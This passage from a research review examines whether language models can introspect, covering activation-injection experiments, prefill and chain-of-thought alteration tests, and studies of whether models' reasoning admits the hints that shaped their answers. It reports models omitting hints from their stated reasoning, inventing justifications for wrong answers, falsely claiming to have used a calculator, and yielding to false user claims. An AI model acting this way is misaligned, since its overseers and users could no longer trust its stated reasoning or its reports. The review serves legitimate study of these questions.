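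Newer models can also lose earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each model can read the reasoning of only some other models. If a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the software drops Fable's reasoning and Opus answers without it.

Removing a stretch of text also removes its keys and values, and the model has to process everything after the gap again. This includes the visible answer, which gets new keys and values computed as if it had followed the question directly. The question comes before the gap, so the same model computes the same states for it as it did the first time. An answer that had formed by the end of the question is therefore still available, but the model has lost any sign of what happened to that answer during the removed reasoning.

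Such a model could at best compare its first leaning with its final answer. If they match, it cannot distinguish an answer that never changed from one that changed several times and then changed back, as the preferred moves in the grid experiment often did. After a switch between models, the new model can find only its own first leaning, which may differ from that of the model that did the reasoning.

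### Four routes to the same sentence

Suppose a model answers the Mbappé question, gives its three lines of reasoning and then, when asked, replies "I had already decided". It could have produced this reply in at least four ways.

| Route | What the report depends on | What would change the report | Introspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the stored state | What the model represented before it reasoned | Altering that state while the text stays the same | Yes, if the report is also true |
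| Recomputing the answer | The question, which the model works through again | A harder or easier question | No |
| Inferring from the transcript | The written reasoning | Different reasoning for the same answer | No, on Lindsey's conditions |
| Repeating a general belief | Training, or claims in the prompt about how models work | Different claims about models in general | No |

A model that recomputes finds that it can answer the question immediately and infers that it did so before. This inference will often be correct, and an outsider without access to the model could not always reach the same conclusion. But the report would be based on what the model can do now, so it would be the same even if something unusual had happened the first time. Singh and colleagues make a related point about models trained to predict their own behavior. Such a model may simply simulate its own response, which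 uses information that others lack but does not require the model to represent its own states.

Reading and recomputing are also the hardest routes to tell apart, because the same model given the same question will normally reach the same early answer both times. Lindsey describes them as two ends of a spectrum, since a model can attend to anything between the raw words of the question and its finished prediction. To separate them, a researcher has to make the stored state differ from what the text would produce. For example, one could steer the model toward "no" only at the colon, then let it reason its way to "yes". If the model reads its stored state, it should report that it first leaned toward "no". If it recomputes from the question, it should report that it leaned toward "yes" from the start.

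The other two routes leave clearer evidence. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' work with a Qwen model, a poetic text about salience and attention raised the probability of the model answering "yes, I detect an injected thought" to 47% when nothing had been injected. The answer depended on what the prompt suggested about the model, and injecting a concept made "yes" less likely.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found signs that some models rely on the transcript. Fifteen models each chose the better of two AI responses and were then told, in a friendly tone, that they had chosen the other one. When their reasoning was still in the conversation, nine of them accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. Wu then repeated the test with only the choice left in the first turn. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, and three other models also accepted it significantly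 more often. Six models almost never accepted it in either version.

If DeepSeek-R1 had been drawing on a stored preference, the missing reasoning should have mattered less. But the test cannot show what the model had detected, because a model may detect the error and still agree with the user. Wu found that when the user openly pushed thirteen of these models to change their choice, they gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

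### The word the model did not choose

Lindsey's best test of whether a model consults its earlier states uses words that the model did not write. Many developer tools let users place text in the model's turn as though the model had produced it, which researchers call a prefill. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled a random word such as "bread" as the answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

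In a second version, Lindsey added a direction representing bread to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. He had computed this direction by recording the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracting the average for other words. The text of the conversation was the same, with "bread" still prefilled, but Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often, and some of its answers described it as intentional.

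Lindsey ran this on 50 random pairs of sentences and words, with several controls:

- Injecting an unrelated concept tested whether any disturbance would do. The effect depended on the concept matching the word.
- Injecting the right concept after the word, while the model read the follow-up question, did not make the model disown the word less often.
- The model also had to copy out the sentence under injection, to check that it could still read it.

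The effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the concept slightly past the middle of the model's layers. Models noticed injected concepts best when the injection was about two-thirds of the way up, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the other models showed smaller ones.

Since the text never changed, the model cannot have inferred its reply from the transcript or from a general belief alone. If the injected concept had only made the model more favorable to the word "bread", the late injection should have worked too, but it failed. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads check whether the word in the answer, represented by the query, is consistent with what the model was about to say, represented by the keys.

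This is good evidence that a reply about a past output can depend on a state stored before that output, but weaker evidence that the state was an intention. With "bread" active throughout the sentence, the model may have represented something like an earlier intention to say "bread", or only that bread fitted what it was reading. Either would make the word look less like an accident. The copying test shows that the model still had access to the words of the sentence, but their meaning may still have shifted toward bread.

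The experiment also does not directly address whether an answer preceded its reasoning. A consistency check compares two contents to see whether they match. The model does not have to represent which came first, because its attention heads may attend to earlier positions by default. In Lindsey's setup, the intention also comes just before the word, with no chain of thought between them in which the intention could change or fade. The same kind of check could in principle compare the model's leaning at the colon with its answer many lines later, and the result would be useful for a model to report.

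The claim "I meant to say it" was false, since Lindsey had supplied the word, even though the reply was grounded in an earlier state. The models also made up reasons for why the word had come to mind, when the real cause was a vector they had not been told about. In one example the explanation was plausible and the model stood by it. In the "bread" example the model treated its own explanation as bizarre and backed away from it. Lindsey did not count such retreats as disowning the word, so the measured effect includes some half-hearted claims to have meant it.

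A single reply can therefore combine something that depends on the model's earlier state with something the model has invented. Shkolnikov saw something similar when the software drew an option at random and the models' explanations followed whichever option it drew. When the prompt had supplied both a choice and a reason, the models gave that reason. If a model says "I had already decided, because footballers often tackle like that", its claim to have already decided could depend on its earlier state even if the reason is invented.

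G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, intervened on the cache. They gave Llama 3.1 70B pairs of prompts such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis", and had the model answer and then judge whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Across 50 runs of an open-ended prompt, this model settled on the same topic much more often than the version without chat training, so there was probably a choice to remember. The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's prompt with those of the other prompt in the pair.

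When the model had freely chosen a food, the swap could make it claim that its answer was prefilled. This worked in all eight subject areas, though the timing varied. In the other direction, the swap made a prefill about haggis look intended after the model had correctly recognized it as a prefill. Across five areas, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" started between 0.56 and 0.99, then fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete. The model apparently uses the stored prompt to reach a verdict when it has to judge, rather than relying on a verdict it reached earlier.

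But the swapped keys and values contain the whole other prompt, including its request for haggis. A model that worked out from scratch how it would respond to "Describe haggis" would give the same report as one that retrieved a stored intention. Lindsey's injection doesn't change the prompt's words, so it distinguishes somewhat better between reading an earlier intention and recomputing the response.

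### Recognizing altered reasoning

A random word after an unrelated sentence is about as conspicuous as a prefill can be. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered the reasoning itself. They took finished chains of thought for science, general knowledge and mathematics questions, changed half of them, and asked four large open models (from OpenAI, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba) to identify the changed ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

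The models generally did only modestly better than chance, and the difference was often not significant. On the science and general knowledge questions, most results were no better than chance even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. Replacing the reasoning with another model's gave similar results. In all of these tests, the models were warned that something might have changed. In early trials without a warning, they performed at chance.

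Napa and colleagues then tested whether the models were better at noticing changes to their own chain of thought than to another model's. The models did about equally well on both, and no model showed a significant difference. When told that a step had changed and asked to find it, they were right only a few percent of the time if the step had been deleted or paraphrased. They found an inserted step that had nothing to do with the problem in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but any attentive reader could find such a step.

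These results fit a model that judges the text as an outsider would. They are weaker evidence about memory than they seem, because the model never wrote the original version in this conversation and so has no stored record of it. It still predicts, at each point, how the text will continue, and those predictions should fit its own reasoning better than another model's. Either the difference is too small to help, or the models don't use it when they answer.

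Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, got somewhat better results with eight models, including several from Anthropic. They asked about harmless preferences, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept only questions on which a model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice, as reasoning, as the start of the answer or as an earlier turn. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the type, and never flagged its own text. Its best result corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 68% (the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct rejections). With the most helpful instructions, it recognized 95% of inserted reasoning, but warning the models in advance also made them raise more false alarms.

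Recognizing an insertion was largely separate from resisting it. When Wang and colleagues inserted the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but still went along with it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its usual preference without flagging anything. With inserted reasoning, returning without flagging was more common than flagging and complying (25% against 11%). A stable preference can thus restore the usual answer without appearing in the model's report. The model need not remember anything, since it may simply prefer indie games again when it gets to the answer.

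The cues behind correct reports were often superficial. A mismatch in style made models more likely to say they hadn't written a text. On software repair tasks, some models were more willing to claim work as their own when it was successful. Claude Opus 4.6 denied doing almost all of the work in that setting, including most of its own successful work. In one set of transcripts, the software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for its verdict. A model that relies on such cues can be right about who wrote a text without using any earlier state.

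In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested 19 open models by replacing "the" with another word, such as "scarf", whenever a model wrote it, while the model was still writing its answer. Cetoli did not ask the models about the change afterwards. All 19 models assigned lower probabilities to their own next words than to the words of an undisturbed answer, by a factor of about 1.7 on average in the most affected model. Yet fewer than 0.1% of replies mentioned that a word had been substituted, while between 1% and 46%, depending on the model, mentioned that a word was out of place.

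Cetoli says the rise in surprise shows the model registering the change internally. That claim seems too strong, because an odd word makes the continuation harder to predict no matter who wrote it. The models were also at a disadvantage, since the software kept replacing words while they tried to comment on the problem. Most of the replies became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word.

When the models did comment, they usually gave an innocent explanation. One blamed a typo in the user's question. Another, which had supposedly ended a sentence about the days of the week with "Rowboat", apologized and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Lindsey's models gave similar explanations for "bread". In this case, however, nobody had injected the concept of a rowboat beforehand, so the model had no earlier state that could have made the word seem like its own.

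## How well models report changes made to their own activations

When a model says it had already decided on its answer, researchers usually have no independent record to check the claim against, because probes and interruptions only estimate when an answer formed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a state in the model, which they do by adding a direction to its activations. They then know which direction they added, where and how strongly, and they can randomly choose which trials receive it while keeping the text the same.

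### Asking about an injected thought

Lindsey told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey injected the direction for one of 50 random words from just before the question until the end of the reply.

A reply counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly, and stayed coherent. The requirement about order enforces Lindsey's internality condition. In one trial that failed this requirement, a model denied detecting anything, mentioned its "typical amphitheaters", found this odd and changed its answer.

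Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results probably inflates the 20% somewhat, but a model that could not do the task at all would be unlikely to name the right concept that often at any setting.

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions to which Opus 4.1 normally answers no, and the model did not say yes more often. An injection might also make the model more likely to talk about a concept such as oceans, and the model might claim to detect a thought only because that lets it mention the concept. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept even if it detected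 nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

Most trials failed, however. The model often failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones disrupted its replies. In one case it claimed to see a speck of dust. When Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had changed the wording of the reply even though the model denied detecting it. An early answer could similarly shape a model's reasoning while the model denies having had one.

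The models also needed a prompt that told them what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

### A large test that found no ability

Ferrara got a very different result in August 2026 with a set of tests called Open-Weight Masked Introspection, run on eight open models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters. While the models processed questions from standard benchmarks, Ferrara altered parts of their activations, for example by zeroing or rescaling them, rather than injecting concepts. Ferrara then asked the models whether their computation had changed and how confident they were.

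Ferrara compared these reports with three controls:

- In sham trials, the models got the same questions without any alteration.
- In other trials, Ferrara pushed the activations in a random direction, ideally just hard enough to disturb the output as much as the real alteration did. A model that notices only general damage would report both equally often.
- A separate, unaltered copy of the model saw only the visible text, to show how much an outsider could infer.

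In over 78,000 measurements, no model reliably distinguished altered trials from sham trials. The most precise estimate, from 11,216 pairs of trials with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, is an AUROC of about 0.5007. Ferrara also calculated that any advantage over guessing consistent with the data is below 0.15 percentage points. The evidence for the other six models is much more limited because the test that covered all eight has only 508 usable pairs. The d′ over those pairs was zero, but scores for individual models ranged from −0.43 to 0.53.

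Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed. In the eight-model test, Mistral-7B reported a change on 95% of altered trials, but also on 90% of sham trials. Many replies, especially from Mistral, were unreadable, and Ferrara excluded those trials. Counting them as failures to report a change lowers the d′ for the 11,216 pairs from 0.004 to −0.12, so neither analysis shows any sign of detection.

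Yet the activations contained information about whether they had been altered. Probes at the altered layer identified the altered trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75% in Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. In later layers, the probes made no errors on their 48 test examples. A probe can detect a change that nothing in the network uses, as the random network in Rubin and colleagues' experiment showed. But Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report such changes, and it got all 200 test trials right, so a model can learn to use this information in its reports. Ferrara concludes that the original models lack a path from the internal state to the report.

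Qwen answered "no change" on every trial, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 on altered trials and 0.86 on sham trials. Confidence alone distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647. An overseer could make some use of this signal, but it may not be evidence of introspection. Ferrara distinguishes reports based on detecting a change from reports that the change merely disrupts, and such a disruption could lower Qwen's stated confidence without any part of the model detecting the change.

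### Tracing the reports inside the model

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey (2026), looked for mechanisms in Gemma 3 27B that connect an injected thought to the model's report of it. We would expect to find little such machinery if the report were just a side effect of the disturbance. They injected 500 concepts, and at the layer and strength they mainly used, the model detected 39% of the injections with no false alarms.

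They measured detection and identification separately. To test identification alone, they started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model name the concept. Detection worked best when they injected the concept in the middle layers, while identification kept improving as they moved the injection toward the late layers. Identification is the less interesting ability, because the injected direction already pushes the model toward the word, as in Lindsey's "love" example.

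Macar and colleagues found that the model's default answer is no when it is asked whether a concept was injected. A set of "gate" features, which are patterns in the model's later layers, promotes this answer. Earlier features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, respond to the injected concept and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each contributes very little. When the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time.

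The researchers also tested whether detection depends on a single direction that favors "yes". If it did, pushing the activations one way might trigger a report, but pushing them the opposite way should not. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and pushed the activations from the first concept toward the second, then separately from the second toward the first. The model detected both pushes in 23.3% of the pairs. A general bias toward "yes" may contribute to detection, but it cannot explain this result.

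The ability depends on how developers train the model after it has learned to predict text. The "base" version of Gemma, which lacks this later training, reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not researchers had injected one. Researchers can also test versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at each stage of training. That model began to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one only after preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two responses.

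Training can also hide a model's ability to detect these changes. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts in the same way they learn to refuse. If so, a model's claim that it had not chosen its answer before reasoning could also be a trained denial.

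The gate heads that Zou and colleagues found play a similar role in models with only 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters. In the ten-position task, these models named the right position 54%, 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers selected the concepts that each model located best. The 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, also named a position on 37% of trials in which nothing was injected. But injecting random directions of the same size led to worse-than-chance results, so the models were not simply detecting that something large had been added.

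Zou and colleagues combined the outputs of the gate heads from an injection at one position with the outputs of the location-selecting heads from an injection at a second position. The models named the second position 38% to 40% of the time and the first 3% to 5% of the time.

The two studies locate the gates in different components. Zou and colleagues found them in attention heads, while Macar and colleagues found that removing whole attention layers made little difference and that the parts of the network that process one token at a time mattered more. The difference may come from the tasks, since Zou's models had to retrieve a location from earlier tokens. As Lindsey suspects, models may well have several narrow mechanisms for different kinds of report and no general ability to inspect their activations.

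### What a model detects when it says yes

Singh and colleagues accept that the injected-thought test requires access to something inside the model, because the text contains no clue about the injection, but they question what the model has detected. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where its activations were altered, so a model that notices only that something is unusual would get the same score as one that detects the alteration.

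To test whether models could distinguish changes to their activations from manipulation through the prompt, the researchers added trials in which the prompt stated that the model was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only options were an injected thought and nothing, but they also often classified the obsession prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added manipulation through the prompt as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose the option that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two manipulations apart.

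Similarly, seven of the eight models in Ferrara's results reported a change more often after a random disturbance than after the targeted one. Phi-4 reported a change 58% of the time after the random disturbance and 30% of the time after the targeted one.

Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal anomaly is introspection if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge a problem with using the obsession prompts to test self-monitoring. Such a prompt does change the model's state, and a model could be aware of that state without knowing where it came from, just as people can have a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it on the radio that morning.

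Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that models can partly separate an injected concept from the text. Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. Every model did well above chance on the two tasks combined. But Lindsey did not ask the models whether a given word came from the text or from their activations, which is the question Singh's models got wrong.

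Singh and colleagues seem right that a model's report of "I detect an injected thought" is weaker evidence than it sounds. They do not claim that models register nothing about themselves, and their results do not show this. But a vague sense that something is unusual would be of little use for recognizing an early answer, because the model would have to report that it had settled on "plausible" before it wrote the steps.

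Some evidence suggests that models often cannot identify what they have detected. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that open models can detect an injection without identifying the concept, and often guess a common word. Lindsey's experiments with random directions are consistent with this. Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials when random directions were injected at a higher strength, and the words it named in these and similar trials followed no clear pattern.

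The content of an injection affects whether a model detects it, although Lederman and Mahowald call detection "content-agnostic". Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that their models located well with concepts that they located badly. The two groups differed little in the size of the internal change and more in how well the change lined up with what the gate heads respond to. A model may therefore detect injections of some concepts and not others, while having little ability to name the concept injected.

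Lederman and Mahowald also suggest that an injected concept makes the ordinary text of the prompt look unlikely to the model, which then infers that something is wrong. Macar and colleagues interpret their evidence as showing that this explains only some of the detection.

Singh and colleagues also examined a different kind of test, which provides much weaker evidence for introspection. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had labeled sentences according to the activations they produced in a model, then shown the model some labeled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before any layer has processed it. The probe predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the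 more common label.

This finding applies to reports of early answers, which a model could base on how easy the question looks, but not to injected thoughts, which are not in the input.

### Descriptions that would fit any model

Models can also draw on what they know about AI in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behavior. In one of their nine evaluations, a model estimated, for each of many subjects, how often it would give up a correct answer when the user objected. The researchers then correlated the estimates with what the model did, where 1 would mean that the estimates tracked its behavior perfectly and 0 that they did not track it at all.

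| What the model or models were asked | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The other models about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |

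The other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own answers did. Frontier and near-frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek did not describe themselves noticeably more accurately than smaller models did. For behaviors that would be harmful at a high rate, the models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general.

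On some of the evaluations, the models behaved roughly alike, so each had little specific to itself to describe. But on those that tested whether a model breaks rules while acting as an agent, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the model, and the correlations for self-description were still only 0.01 and 0.08.

These results don't contradict Lindsey's, because a model might be able to report a state that is active now without being able to predict its own behavior across many situations. But they suggest a control for reports such as "I had already decided". A researcher could also ask the model whether AI models in general would decide early when given the same question. If that answer is just as accurate, the model's report about itself doesn't show that it has special access to its own states.

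### Why the studies disagree

The injected-thought studies and Ferrara's tests are easier to compare on a common scale. For a report that is simply yes or no, the AUROC depends only on the difference between the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H - F}{2}$$

| Study and model | Yes, after a change | Yes, without a change | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0% | about 0.60 |
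| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 0% | about 0.70 |
| Ferrara, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Ferrara, Mistral-7B | 95% | 90% | 0.53 |

Lindsey's figure is conservative because a hit also required identifying the right concept. The Mistral figure comes from only 74 pairs and falls to 0.501 in Ferrara's larger sample. Even the best of these models would monitor its own activations poorly, but the first two clearly did something that Ferrara's models did not.

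Size probably explains part of the difference. Ferrara tested no model above 15 billion parameters, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's tests. Macar and colleagues also found that the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 detected more injections than Gemma. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Zou and colleagues got positive results with models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, located concepts well above chance in Zou's task but had an AUROC of 0.482 in Ferrara's, though that figure comes from only 56 pairs.

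The stricter controls don't explain the disagreement either, because Ferrara's models also failed a simpler test, telling altered trials from sham trials, and Lindsey's models passed a comparison of that kind. Ferrara closely matched the random disturbance to the real one only for Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral, the random disturbance was about 40% too strong, and for the other six models Ferrara did not match its effect on the output at all. These mismatches would matter a great deal if the models had passed the simpler test.

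The remaining possible explanation is that the tasks differed. Lindsey, Macar and Zou all added directions that stand for concepts and searched for the layer and strength that worked best. Ferrara's alterations had no particular meaning, and most models were tested at only one layer and one strength. If detection depends on whether a change matches what certain parts of the model respond to, many of Ferrara's alterations may not have triggered those parts. Ferrara also tested other layers and components in three models and still found no evidence of detection, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to be the only reason.

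The form of the answer may also matter. Ferrara's models had to reply in a fixed data format. Macar and colleagues found that requiring a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma, though not in the much larger Qwen3. Zou's models had to choose among ten positions and "none", which may make it easier to overcome a tendency to say that nothing happened. Testing Llama 3.1 8B on both kinds of alteration with both kinds of question would be a good way to settle this. For now, the results are consistent with some models having a narrow ability to detect some injected concepts, which depends heavily on how the question is asked.

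### From an injected thought to an ordinary answer

An injected thought does not fit its context, and Lindsey suggests that models may detect it by comparing their activations with what would be normal at that point. It is normal for a model to lean toward "plausible" after reading the Mbappé question, so this mechanism should not respond to that leaning. Even a model that detected every injected thought might therefore be unable to tell that it had already settled on its answer.

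Failure to detect an injection is also only weak evidence that a model cannot report its ordinary states. Models do not normally encounter injections during training, and there is no obvious reason they would learn to report them. Information about whether they have already reached an answer might be more useful, for example for deciding when to stop reasoning. Ferrara therefore says that the results support conclusions about undisturbed computation only indirectly.

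The timing also differs. In Lindsey's main test, the injected concept remained active while the model replied, whereas a model may form an early answer thousands of tokens before anyone asks about it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues came closer to this situation by removing the concept before asking. But their model only had to say whether an injection had occurred, not whether the injected state came before some other step.

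Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, distinguishes reports on states that occur in normal operation from reports on injected ones, and points out that researchers can check some of the former too. In some models, for example, each layer sends every token to a few of its many specialized subnetworks. The text does not show which subnetworks the layer chose, but software can record the choice exactly. When a model settles on an answer is also a natural state, though it is harder to measure. A direct test would leave the activations unchanged, use probes to find equally difficult questions on which the model settled early or late, and check whether its reports reflect that difference.

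## What models say about how they reached an answer

Researchers can also check a model's account of how it reached an answer without disturbing its activations, if they know independently what caused the answer. They can trace the computation that produced it, or plant something that changes the answer and see whether the model mentions it.

### Carrying the one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, arrives at its outputs. Their method breaks the model's activations into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and graphs which features influenced which on a particular prompt. The graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so the researchers also suppressed features in the original to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

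To add 36 and 59, Haiku runs two calculations side by side. One estimates the sum as "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had got this answer, Haiku said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

Part of this explanation is close to the truth, since the model does use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of the carried 1 and column of tens that the model described. Lindsey and colleagues think the two differ because models learn to add and to explain addition separately. Training builds circuits that produce correct sums, while the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and nothing makes the two agree. Haiku's reply is what one would expect from a model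 that repeats a general belief about how people add.

The same researchers examined three chains of thought. In one, Haiku needs the square root of 0.64 as a step in a longer calculation. The graph shows that it does find this value by computing the square root of 64.

In another case, one step was to find the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it does not have, and gave a number. The graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out that their method missed some computation. For example, the model might be more likely to give certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

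The last case uses the same cosine, but the user claims to have got 4 by working the problem out by hand. The next step in the problem is to multiply the cosine by 5. Haiku divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine is 0.8, although it is about 0.76 in radians. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently led to the new one, whereas in the square root problem it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

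This is unusually direct evidence that an answer came before its reasoning. A probe can show only that the answer was readable early, but the graph and the interventions show that the model derived the step from the answer. However, the user supplied the answer, and the researchers chose these prompts because they already suspected what they would find. Their method gives them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and it could not show why Haiku used the suggested answer at all.

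### Hints in the prompt

Tracing circuits takes a lot of work for each prompt, so most researchers instead add something to the prompt to influence the answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, for example by attributing one of the answers to an authority. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their chains of thought did not mention it.

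Anthropic used this design in 2025 with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option A. Others were statements that the model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

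Anthropic also trained Claude in settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. Claude learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often made up a case for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, a hint marks fish as the correct answer to a question about what increases the risk of cancer, and the model argues at length that fish is correct.

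Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to twelve open models from nine families. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, and another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint whenever it had changed the answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with almost no relation to model size. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

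| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged a hint least often when it concerned a choice they had supposedly already made. The earlier conversation was made up, so they had no decision of their own to remember. But the prompt stated the supposed choice, so a model that changed its answer because of it could simply have said so.

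DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, almost twice the rate Anthropic had found. Young suggests that this is because the hints were more explicit and the judge's standard was looser, and that the model may also have changed in the meantime. A 2026 replication with thirty models also failed to reproduce Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek-R1 and found that the measured rate could depend heavily on the judge. With an older Claude model as judge, the rate was far lower than with a newer one on the same transcripts, and close to Anthropic's 39%. Without correct labels for the transcripts, we can't tell which judge is right, so I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

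Anthropic has said in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that tests of this kind no longer work because recent Claude models rarely use the hints. The 2026 replication found that this was an overstatement, as all the Claude models it covered still followed some wrong hints. The newer ones did so less than the models in Anthropic's original experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mentioned them. Outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning for most of the newest models, so a model may have mentioned a hint that the summary left out.

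All thirty models also acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. When a hint is correct, a model may reach the same answer by itself, so it is unclear whether the hint influenced it. But the difference remained after the replication excluded questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. Tests that use only wrong hints, like Young's, may therefore overstate how forthcoming models are.

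A hint can change a model's answer without settling it before the reasoning begins. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up during the reasoning, mostly without being mentioned. In that case, a model that said "I had already decided" would be wrong, even though the hint determined its answer. Hint experiments test whether a model reports that the hint influenced it, which is easier than reporting when the influence took effect.

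### Omitting, denying and misdescribing a cause

The most common finding, and the hardest to interpret, is that a model leaves a hint out of its stated reasoning. Leaving it out is not the same as denying that the hint mattered, and the reasons the model does give are not necessarily false. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the computation that produces an explanation may never use the information about the hint, or may use it without naming it. The transcript looks the same in both cases.

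Models often mention a hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers influenced by a hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8%, neither did. Young found that GPT-OSS 120B mentioned hints in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Both results come from keyword searches, which also count passing mentions. They still show that a final answer can omit something the model has just written, so an omission is poor evidence that the information was unavailable to the model.

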